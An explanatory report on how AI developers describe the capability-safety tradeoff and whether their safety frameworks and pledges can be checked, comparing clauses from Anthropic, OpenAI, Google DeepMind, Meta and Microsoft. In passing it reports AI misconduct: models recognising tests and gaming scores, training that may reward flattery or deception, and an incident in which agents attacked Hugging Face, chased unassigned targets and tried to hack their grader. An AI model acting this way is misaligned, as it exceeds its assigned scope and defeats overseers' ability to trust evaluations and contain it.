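# How AI developers disclose the tradeoff between capability and safety, and whether their commitments can be checked

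## The tradeoff and the documents that describe it

The capability-safety tradeoff is the choice an AI developer faces when a step that makes a model safer also makes it less useful, slower to build or more expensive to run. The companies that build the most advanced general-purpose models, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, describe this choice in policies, test reports and essays. Some also promise to hold a model back if they cannot make it safe enough. These promises vary widely in how strictly they bind the company and how much of the evidence outsiders can see.

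Capability is how well a model performs tasks, measured with a stated method and a stated amount of effort to bring out its best performance. The definition includes effort because a model that fails a test may pass it with a different prompt, further training or better tools. Controllability is how reliably people can direct, monitor, correct and stop a model. It is one part of safety, which also includes how well a model resists deliberate misuse. A safeguard is any measure that lowers the risk from a model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, monitoring its use or restricting access to it.

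### Why capability and control pull apart

Safeguards can block useful work because people with very different aims send the same request. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence survey that more than 100 experts helped guide, gives the example of a question about weaknesses in national plans against biological attack, which either a health official or a terrorist could ask. A filter strict enough to stop the terrorist will also turn away some officials, a fault known as over-refusal. "Unlearning", which is further training meant to erase a dangerous skill, also removes the skill's legitimate uses. Filters also need extra computing power.

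Autonomy raises a different difficulty. An agent, a model that uses tools and carries out many steps on its own, is worth more to a customer the less attention it needs. A programming agent that asks permission before every command is easy to supervise but hardly faster than the programmer. Without the permission step it can work overnight, but a mistake may reach a live system before anyone sees it. A developer can limit the harm by confining the agent to a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment, but Bengio and colleagues point out that this also limits the tasks it can finish. Putting a person in charge of each decision helps only partly, because some decisions come too fast for people and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

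Safety testing also takes time, and a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to a less cautious competitor. As models become more capable, evaluators have to do more work to get a trustworthy result. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested, and that they have become better at finding loopholes that earn a high score without doing the task.

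### Why they can rise together

A model that follows instructions better is both more useful and easier to direct. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed this at OpenAI in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. They started with GPT-3, which had been trained only to predict the next piece of text, and trained it further on example answers written by people. They then collected people's rankings of the model's answers and trained a separate "reward model" to predict those rankings. Finally, they trained GPT-3 to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Human raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). On tasks where answers should use only information from the supplied text, the models trained this way made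 things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

That is good evidence that usefulness and obedience to instructions can improve together. It is weaker evidence about control in the full sense, because the raters judged single answers to ordinary requests from OpenAI's customers, not whether a person could correct or stop a model in the middle of a long task. Bengio and colleagues also note that too much training of this kind, which rewards human approval, may lead a model to flatter or deceive the people who rate it. And as systems have become more dependable, companies have put many more of them to work, so there is more for people to supervise even if each system fails less often.

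### The frontier and the alignment tax

A version of a system is on the capability-safety frontier if no other available version is better on one of the two measures and at least as good on the other. Suppose a developer has four versions of a model, each with a capability score and a safety score out of 100. Version A has 90 and 60, B has 80 and 80, C has 75 and 70, and D has 60 and 90. C is behind the frontier because B scores higher on both measures. The other three are on it. Replacing C with B involves no tradeoff, since both scores improve. Replacing A with B does, since it gives up ten points of capability for twenty of safety. If the developer then finds a technique that yields a version with 90 and 80, A and B both drop off the frontier, and the developer no longer has to choose between them.

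When a developer announces that its new model is both more capable and safer than the last, the claim may well be true, but it doesn't show whether the developer gave anything up. To find out, outsiders would need to know about the versions the developer decided against, and they seldom do. The two scores are also a simplification, because safety has many parts. A version can be better at refusing questions about weapons and worse at accepting correction.

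The alignment tax is the capability, speed or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. Two early papers tested for it in language models. Askell, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), gave models of seven sizes a long prompt made of 14 fictional conversations with a well-behaved assistant. The smallest models did worse on language and coding tests with the prompt than without it, while the larger ones did about equally well either way. Ouyang and colleagues used the term for a loss in their own experiment, in which further training made GPT-3 worse at public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. They greatly reduced the loss by mixing in some of the original text-prediction training, and raters liked the answers as much as before. They wanted a low tax because developers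 may not adopt a method that makes a model perform much worse.

Neither paper measured the burdens developers may take on today, such as weeks of delay or constant monitoring of thousands of agents. Even the alignment tax from training alone varies a great deal. In *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025), a stronger alignment setting lowered a Qwen model's score on a school mathematics test from 82 to 65.5 and a similarly sized Llama model's score from 57 to 55, while both became more truthful. The paper describes the loss in reasoning as slight, which fits the Llama result but hardly fits the Qwen result. A developer's report of a small alignment tax therefore means little unless it names the model, the safeguard and the test.

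### What each document is for

Six kinds of document describe how a company handles the tradeoff between capability and safety. The developer or one of its executives writes all of them.

| Document | What it is for | When it appears | Approval from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The developer's policy on which risks it tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a stated level of capability | A standing text that the developer revises | Usually none, though some laws now require a framework |
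| System card | Tests, results and safeguards for a particular model | With a model's release | Usually none; outside testers may contribute results |
| Risk report | An argument, with evidence, about the risk from all the developer's models, including unreleased ones | Periodically | No general requirement; a developer may invite reviewers |
| Annual responsible-AI report | An overview of policies and processes across the company | Yearly | Usually none |
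| Executive essay | A leader's view of the risks and of what companies or governments should do | At any time | None |
| Legal filing | Information that the law requires for a regulator, a court or investors | On dates set by law or by a court | The recipient may challenge it; accepting it does not certify that it is true |

The safety framework is the most important document for judging a promise because developers normally put their conditions there. These conditions usually take the form of if-then commitments, which the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, explained in a September 2024 primer. If a model has a certain capability, then certain safeguards must be in place, and the developer will delay the model if they are not. In the primer's example, the "if" is a model that could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a weapon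 of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably defeat a determined attempt to get such advice, and must store it so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it.

If-then commitments are attractive because people who disagree about the danger can agree on them. Those who expect the capability soon get safeguards soon, while those who think it will never arrive expect to do little more than run some tests. The weakness is that it's hard to tell when the "if" condition has been met. A direct test would mean asking untrained people to build a weapon with the model's help, so developers use easier substitutes such as biology question sets. A poor result on an easy substitute is some reassurance, provided the testers tried hard to get the best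 out of the model. A good result is much less conclusive, because real weapons work is harder than answering questions. For this reason, some developers leave a buffer and act when a model comes near the threshold.

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, compares twelve company frameworks. Nine of them contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. A company that has a framework has therefore not necessarily promised to halt development.

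A system card gives test results that readers can compare with such conditions, along with basic facts about the model's training and limitations. Much of the testing still takes place inside the companies, as Kumari reported in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* in November 2026. Companies also tend to publish a card when they release a model, but they use some models internally before release or without ever releasing them. Bengio and colleagues note that leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use. The risk report is meant to cover this internal use.

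The annual responsible-AI report is broader and usually gives less detail on any one model. It is mainly useful for showing which committees and processes a company has. A related report follows a common template from the G7 group of governments, and at least 20 developers have published one. ExecutExecutives' essays and speeches often disclose news sooner. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the leaders of the two companies separately called for tighter rules and pointed to their own decisions to pause the testing and release of some models. Such statements can reveal what a company has done, but a company can easily drop a promise made in an essay unless it also writes the promise into its framework.

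Legal filings have become more important since Anthropic's public share offering on 19 November 2026, which raised more than $81 billion (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #86*). Investors can bring claims against a company that misleads them, which gives the wording of a filing more weight than that of an essay. The threat of such claims also encourages companies to list every risk they can think of, so a warning in a filing is poor evidence that the company expects the harm to happen.

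### How frameworks spread

METR put forward the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first in September of that year. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. By December 2025 twelve of the twenty had done so. Of the rest, according to METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, IBM had only summarised its existing practices, Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices, and six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had published none. Governments also began to turn the practice into law. The European Union issued a code of practice in 2025 to help developers comply with its AI Act, and California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington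 think tank's study of developments up to June 2026, found that the state bills that became law were modest and close to existing industry practice, while the most demanding bills had failed. The approaching legal deadlines still prompted Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to publish or update fuller frameworks, though the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or a clear account of who decides. The frameworks also keep changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, five of them since February 2026.

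### What to ask of a statement

A company might write, "We will not release a model until its safeguards are ready." *What was promised?* The promise covers only release, so the company can still train the model and use it internally. It also doesn't say who decides whether the safeguards are ready. *What would show that the promise was kept?* The evidence would include the test results, the standard the safeguards had to meet, and the date of each company decision. *Who can see that evidence?* It may be anyone with the system card, an outside evaluator under a confidentiality agreement, a regulator, or only the company's own staff. The answer often depends on what the company chooses to show. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), from the British House of Commons' Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed statutory powers to access models and independent verification of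 safety claims among the gaps in regulation.

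## How developers describe the tension between capability and control

AI developers describe the tension between capability and control in four main ways. Some say people should accept a less capable system in exchange for control. Some want to reach the same capabilities more slowly, so that safety work can keep up. Some report that a new method has made a model both safer and more useful. Others weigh a model's risks against its benefits. A company may use several of these descriptions, sometimes in one document.

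A statement binds a company firmly only if it contains a number, specifies something the company will lose, and changes a decision the company would otherwise have made. The best-known statements rarely meet all three conditions.

### Giving up capability for control

Microsoft AI, the division that develops Microsoft's own models, set up a team in November 2025 to pursue what it calls "humanist superintelligence". Superintelligence usually means AI that far exceeds human performance at every task. In the essay *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, Microsoft AI's chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman (2025), proposed more limited systems that are aimed at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, and have "real restrictions on autonomy".

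Suleyman argues that a system that keeps improving itself would be difficult to control. Developers would have to contain it (keep it secure and under control) and align it (make it care enough about people not to harm them) for as long as it kept improving. He wrote that nobody he had met, in companies or in research, had a reassuring answer to how they could guarantee this. He expects narrower systems to be easier to contain, and he concludes that developers should put avoiding harm ahead of accelerating.

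The essay contains no figure for the capability Microsoft would give up. In *Microsoft superintelligence team promises to keep humans in charge*, Albergotti (2025) wrote that Microsoft would put human control first "at the expense of maximum capability". The wording is his, but Suleyman told him in an interview for the news site Semafor that developers would have to give up some capability, and called this "a very tough tradeoff". As an example of what control requires, Suleyman wanted people to be able to control models in ordinary language, whereas models calculate with long columns of numbers that people cannot read. This requirement could rule out more efficient ways for a model to reason, but neither Suleyman nor Albergotti estimated how much capability would be lost.

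Suleyman's main example of a restricted system is Microsoft's diagnostic system, which solved 85% of the case challenges that the *New England Journal of Medicine* sets for its readers, while doctors solved about 20% at most. The system gives up breadth, but a hospital may never have wanted breadth, so the restriction does not look like a sacrifice. The hard case for Microsoft would be a general-purpose agent that customers want and that the company cannot fully control.

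He also left Microsoft considerable freedom to develop more capable AI. He told Axios (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*) that the company was pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, because it would improve performance. His essay describes a similar process as very hard to contain. He expected the new team to need "a good year or two" to produce frontier models. Until Microsoft catches up, a promise to stop short of maximum capability requires it to give up little.

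Microsoft's leaders have since used stronger language. In September 2026 its chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that AI that does not help humanity and remain under human control is "not worth pursuing". According to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*, he also promised a code of conduct for Microsoft's own models and a public consultation on it. Suleyman made his most practical suggestion that month in an interview with Herrera (2026), *Microsoft AI chief*, where he said that coordination between companies would mean disclosing to third parties how capable their models are.

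OpenAI took a related position in *People must remain in control of the future*, written by its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, and published on 30 November 2026. The company proposed limiting how intelligent AI becomes relative to people, and requiring developers to show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. Its reason for the limits goes further than Suleyman's. It argued that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Such a system might pursue exactly the goals people gave it through plans nobody could follow, so people could only guess whether to approve or reject each plan.

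OpenAI suggested perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, as the most promising basis for a limit when combined with other tests, but it did not say what the limit should be. In the post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot. OpenAI also wants the limits to rise as confidence in safety grows and as people become more capable, but it does not say who would judge that confidence. In *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, dismissed the whole statement as a "fancy" way of saying there are no limits.

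Downes has a point about the current text, since a company that can raise its own limit whenever it feels confident has not accepted much of a limit. An adjustable limit can still constrain a company if it fixes in advance what must happen before the limit changes. OpenAI came closer to this in a separate post on perplexity, which proposes that developers stay below a common limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. But this is a proposal for the whole industry, and OpenAI did not promise to follow it alone. The only loss OpenAI claimed for itself came from a pause it had already taken, in September, in training and evaluating its most capable models. It said the pause came "at a real competitive cost" but did not give an amount.

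### Slowing down so that safety can catch up

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks developers to take longer to build a system rather than to accept a permanently less capable one. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) defined "pacing" as taking enough time to align and safeguard each model, with outside evaluators confirming that the company has done so. He said explicitly that this did not mean halting training.

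Two developments had changed Amodei's mind about speed. The first, he wrote, was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. The agents went after targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the system grading their work. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similarly misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He did not calculate a probability.

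Extra time helps only if researchers can use it. Amodei thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to deceive, cheat or carry out attacks in any significant way. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can now study the problem. He believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

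This argument depends on whether safety researchers mostly need time with the models they already have, in which case a slower pace helps them a great deal. If they need to see the next generation before they can understand its faults, slowing down also delays some of their work. Amodei's own comparison with 2023 suggests that researchers can learn things from stronger models that they cannot learn from weaker ones. He would presumably reply that current models, which he calls "an almost endless gold mine", already supply more evidence than anyone has had time to study.

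Amodei hoped that a slower industry would provide an "extra year or two," but Anthropic did not promise that delay. The only step Anthropic committed to taking alone was giving embedded evaluators ongoing access to its work, which lets outsiders watch the company but does not slow it. Limits on the rate of progress were to come from agreements among companies in democratic countries, with help from their governments, and from international coordination.

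In November, Amodei (2026) gave more definite numbers in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which outlined a law that would include "speed limits" on using AI to build better AI. He proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve future models. Meanwhile, Anthropic would try a 14-day wait on its own and delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. According to the Associated Press report *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, published by WPXI, Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

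Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, thinks these delays are far too short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he assumes that Anthropic will go through six more generations of models before it can no longer stop its AI. A 14-day wait for each generation adds up to 84 days. Even that may overstate the delay, because Anthropic can continue the same research with its older models while it waits. Häggström argues that a company on course for catastrophe should stop regardless of what its rivals do.

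Amodei rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and that the benefits of AI are great, and he believes developers can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objected that Amodei explains neither why he holds this belief nor how he would find out that it was wrong. Because the promise depends on that belief, the decision to stop rests entirely with Anthropic, whereas a promise to stop at a particular test result would give outsiders something to check.

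### Claims that little is lost

Claims that safety and usefulness can increase together usually follow the example of OpenAI's early work on training GPT-3 with human feedback. OpenAI has since made similar claims about two methods aimed more directly at safety.

In December 2024 OpenAI described deliberative alignment, which teaches a model the text of its safety rules and trains it to reason about them before answering. OpenAI reported that o1, which it trained this way, resisted jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards) better than earlier models and refused fewer harmless requests. One of those earlier models was GPT-4o, which did not reason at length before answering. The two differ in much more than their safety training, so some of the improvement may have come from o1's greater general ability.

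OpenAI introduced a training method called safe completions with GPT-5 in August 2025. It had previously trained its models either to comply with a request or to refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. The new method instead rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules. A person who asks about a dangerous chemical might then get advice on handling it, but no instructions for making it. OpenAI compared GPT-5 with its predecessor, o3, and ran controlled experiments on the two training methods. It reported that answers became both safer and more helpful, and that safety improved most on questions whose answers could be put to either harmless or harmful use.

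The controlled experiments are the better evidence because they come closer to changing only the training method. But they compare one kind of safety training with another, and measuring the full alignment tax would require a comparison with a model that had no safety training. A score for helpfulness within the rules also leaves out what the rules themselves prevent, such as giving a vaccine researcher forbidden details that she needs, which neither method allows. The tests also don't show whether an operator can interrupt an agent halfway through a long task.

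Albergotti argued that Microsoft's business customers don't really want superintelligence and would be happy with average intelligence if it were extremely reliable. If he is right, a company that sells to them benefits commercially from control. But he also said that today's models are powerful partly because they are unpredictable.

Amodei makes a similar argument about the whole industry, describing a "race to the top". When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become more interested in the practice, and that customers and the press sometimes create the same pressure. This is his own account of why firms copied Anthropic, and he doesn't count the cases in which they didn't.

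Amodei wrote in the November essay that Anthropic had often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for safety. His most specific example is Mythos, a model that Anthropic held back from February to June 2026. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical article on the software blog Tech Trenches, reports his estimate that the delay probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The article also quotes Anthropic's share prospectus, in which the company warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". A company can believe that caution benefits it in the long run but sets it back in a particular month, so the general claim that caution is beneficial is not evidence that a particular safeguard had no downside.

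### Weighing risks against benefits

Some developers treat safety as one consideration to balance against others. When Google DeepMind introduced its first safety framework in May 2024, it acknowledged that stronger protection against model theft could slow innovation and reduce access, and said it wanted to strike the best balance. Meta wrote in its first framework, in February 2025, that considering both the benefits and risks of AI would let it preserve the benefits while keeping risk at an appropriate level. Both companies have since published fuller frameworks, so these passages show their earlier reasoning rather than their current rules.

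Weighing benefits against risks is attractive because a developer that looked only at risk would never release anything, and people would go without medical advice, better software and much else. But "appropriate" has no fixed meaning, and neither passage names a level of risk that would be too high regardless of the benefits. A company that becomes more optimistic about the benefits can therefore accept more risk without breaking its commitment. The company also does the weighing itself, although it earns much of the reward and other people bear much of the risk. Suleyman's essay asked who should judge whether AI will do more good than harm, but did not answer the question.

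Large expected benefits can make any delay look wrong. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he has pointed out that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. In its techno-optimist manifesto, which Albergotti quotes, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz argued that slowing AI down causes deaths and is therefore a form of murder.

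Amodei shares the hopes but rejects the conclusion, because he argues that developers can change the odds of disaster by how they build AI and how fast. He thinks people too often imagine AI as a roll of the dice with fixed odds, where the only choice is whether to roll. If the odds can change, developers can also choose between getting the benefits sooner at a higher risk and somewhat later at a lower one. Whether a delay is worth it depends on how much it lowers the risk, and Amodei gives no figure for that.

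### From a value to a commitment

Two statements from the end of November 2026 show the difference between a statement of values and a commitment. Suleyman told the news site Axios that "if we can't align it we should not build it", as quoted in The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026). Amodei wrote that for 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic "will not apply that model to research aimed at improving" later models.

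In this sentence, Suleyman states what he thinks is right. He doesn't define "align", name a test, or say who decides that Microsoft has failed and what happens to a half-built model. Microsoft could continue any project by concluding that it will be able to align the result. It is hard to think of an event that would show outsiders the company had broken its word.

Amodei's sentence commits Anthropic to not using a new frontier model for capability research for 14 days after a definite event, so if a team did so on the tenth day, it would break the commitment. But Anthropic decides which models advance the frontier, and it may use them during the 14 days for safety research, which can be hard to distinguish from capability research, as the work on GPT-3 showed. Anthropic also calls the arrangement an experiment, so the company can end it.

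A company may make a precise promise that requires it to give up very little, or express in vague terms a willingness to give up a great deal. The table shows the results of applying the same tests to the main statements.

| Statement | Number | What the company gives up | Decision that changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanist superintelligence, November 2025 (Suleyman) | None | Some breadth and autonomy, with no amount | The kind of system the team prefers to build; no project or release is named |
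| Pacing essay, September 2026 (Amodei) | A hoped-for year or two | Some privacy, through access for evaluators | Whom Anthropic admits to its work; no training or release date |
| Second pacing essay, November 2026 (Amodei) | 14 days; at least six weeks; 60 to 90 days proposed for a law | Early use of new models in capability research; an earlier start to pretraining | How Anthropic uses each new frontier model, and when it trains the next |
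| People must remain in control, November 2026 (OpenAI) | None for the proposed limits | A competitive cost in the past, with no amount | None yet; OpenAI asks the industry to agree on standards |

### The charge of self-interest

Critics often point out that companies benefit from these statements, since calling a product dangerous also tells customers and investors that it is powerful. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote that "existential risk" already serves as Anthropic's marketing department. Tech Trenches noted that Anthropic released a new model ten days after the September essay, and that the November essay appeared eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading.

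The timing is weak evidence of a plan. Anthropic released models and took steps towards its share listing so often in 2026 that an essay published on almost any date would have been close to one of these events. Tech Trenches concedes that it cannot prove anyone timed the statements. The share price is also weak evidence. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the November essay, which doesn't suggest that investors feared the delay, but index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

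Other critics think the companies want rules that suit them. Dave Karpf, who has long analysed the writings of technology executives, accepts that Amodei is sincere but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, because he wants the government to require testing and auditing that Anthropic already carries out. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes the complaint on behalf of smaller firms, which could struggle to pay for compliance that a large company can easily afford. How strong this objection is depends on which companies a law covers. Amodei's proposal would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, which would spare most small developers but could still burden a newcomer trying to catch up.

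Suleyman rejected the charge of self-interest in a television interview after OpenAI disclosed further incidents in September. He said of the warnings, "I don't think it's self-interested," and called them responsible, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft AI chief backs slower development calls after OpenAI’s ‘Hugging Face’ incident*. He compared AI rules to the standards that industry, consumer groups and legislators have worked out for other products people trust. Amodei replies that Anthropic has argued for regulation for years, even though this brought accusations of hype and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit. He has also written that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He wants federal rules to serve mainly as a minimum that states can exceed, and he opposes any weakening of companies'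 liability for harm.

Those last two positions would expose Anthropic to stricter rules and to lawsuits, so they are stronger evidence against the charge than a general statement of good faith. However, Tech Trenches, citing Politico, describes a draft bill that Anthropic was promoting in Congress in October 2026. The bill would have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, and let the government ask a court to halt a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. After the draft became public, an Anthropic policy official said the company would revise the part that overrode state law. About six weeks later, Amodei's essay called for states to remain free to go further.

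## Finding the commitment: triggers, exceptions and revisions

The parts of a promise may be many pages apart in a safety framework. To see what the company has committed itself to, a reader needs to find six pieces:

- the trigger, which is the event that makes the promise apply
- the measurement, which is how the company finds out whether that event has happened
- the required action
- the decision-maker
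- the exceptions
- the rule for changing the text

A promise that sounds firm may not bind a company if it leaves something out. If the promise doesn't say how to measure the trigger, the company may never have to conclude that the trigger has occurred. The company can also rewrite an inconvenient promise at any time if there is no rule for changes.

### Taking one clause apart

The main rule on releases in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is that OpenAI will not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the risks are "sufficiently minimized".

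The trigger is a High rating in one of three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model rates High in biology if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI compares the model with the tools available in 2021, so the spread of other chatbots since then cannot make a dangerous model look harmless. A higher rating, Critical, requires safeguards while the model is in development.

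OpenAI runs tests meant to bring out a model's full capability, but it sets no numerical threshold for "meaningful". If 10% of novices complete a laboratory task without the model and 15% complete it with the model's help, a reader can't tell from the clause whether that increase is enough for a High rating.

"Sufficiently minimized" has the same problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a review on the blog AI Lab Watch, found the 2025 version better organised than its predecessor. It also argued that the framework falls short of a real commitment because the sections on safeguards do not specify how sure OpenAI must be that the safeguards work.

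A model rated Critical can still be released. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, to a small group of vetted customers and rated it Critical, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. The release is compatible with the clause, because a model with a high rating needs safeguards and restricted access is one of them. It was up to OpenAI to judge whether those safeguards were sufficient.

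OpenAI's leadership makes the decision on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group, and a board committee oversees it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and again before it goes to customers. But OpenAI wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, so it is unclear whether the group sees every decision.

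In August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it would revise the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described as a rewrite. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the new version. In the meantime, it has announced some of its most exact rules in blog posts. Under OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the safety, security and research teams get an alert when automated monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

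That rule has a clear trigger, a time limit, a named group of people and a definite action. A violation would be easy to detect, at least for someone with access to the alert records. But OpenAI presents the rule as its current practice, and the post contains no procedure for changing it.

A company may also have two frameworks. In May 2026 OpenAI added a second, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how it meets new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) called the older document "the foundation" of its approach and said it includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance framework. A promise that appears only in the voluntary document may have less legal force, so it matters which document a company quotes.

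### Five clauses side by side

The table below takes one clause from each of five companies' frameworks and, where possible, fills in anything the clause leaves out from elsewhere in the same framework. Anthropic's clause comes from version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The Meta and Microsoft clauses were in force when METR compared the frameworks in December 2025, and Meta has since published a fuller framework. The Google DeepMind clause dates from September 2025.

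| Piece | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | It has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, with clear evidence that no rival will soon have one | A model reaches High | A model reaches a Critical Capability Level | A model reaches the critical risk level and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Microsoft finds a risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate |
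| Measurement | Company judgement; no fixed test | Tests and judgement; no pass mark | Tests and judgement; no pass mark | Whether the model would "uniquely enable" a listed threat | A rating from low to critical, defined in words |
| Required action | Delay development and release as needed until there is a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | No release until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk | No general release without an adequate safety case | Stop development | Pause development and release |
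| Decision-maker | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Missing from the clause; elsewhere, company leadership | A company body, not named | Missing from the clause | Executive officers or their delegates |
| Exceptions | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead | May lower safeguards after a rival's release | Some measures may depend on what rivals do | None stated, but see "uniquely" | None stated, but the rating may allow for tools already available |
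| Rule for changes | The board approves, after consulting a trust; changes made public by the day they take effect | Advisory group recommends, leadership decides | Company may update it | Company may update it | Company may update it |

A safety case, which Google DeepMind requires, is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risks are acceptable.

Under the strictest-sounding clause, Meta "will stop development" only if the model can "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. A company that is still working on a safeguard can say that the second condition has not been met.

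The companies largely agree on whom they don't want a model to help. Anthropic's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons covers people with an undergraduate science degree or similar, and Microsoft's high rating covers people with about the same education. They differ more over what to compare the model with. Google DeepMind uses a world without generative AI, while Anthropic, for novel weapons, gives the example of a world with only the best models of 2023. These fixed baselines stop a developer from arguing that its model adds nothing because other models are already dangerous, an argument that Meta's word "uniquely" allows.

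Microsoft defends its verbal ratings by arguing that methods of assessing risk are still young and that companies need flexibility. Google DeepMind has tried to handle the same uncertainty by acting earlier. In April 2026 it added "Tracked Capability Levels" to its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). A model reaches one of these levels when its risks become significant but not yet critical, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* in the newsletter Frontier Risk. The company must then begin assessing and reducing the risk, but its response need only be "proportionate", and it has not specified how much work that requires. Google DeepMind also raised its security standard for misuse risks, which now covers insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

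Anthropic gives the most detail about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the policy, make the final judgement on risk. The officer also interprets the policy when its meaning is unclear. Staff can report breaches anonymously, and about once a year an outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures, but not whether its decisions were good.

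### How Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, grouped its if-then commitments into "AI Safety Levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the underlying pledge to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic kept this principle when it revised the policy in 2024 and 2025, but changed many of the details.

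On 24 February 2026, Anthropic gave up the pledge. Its new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals' actions from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The strictest measures are now in the second group, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Its main reason is that the total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company pauses while others go ahead with weak safeguards, the least careful ones set the pace, and the company that paused loses its ability to do safety research on advanced models and to influence what happens. Anthropic accepts that this situation has not yet arisen but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

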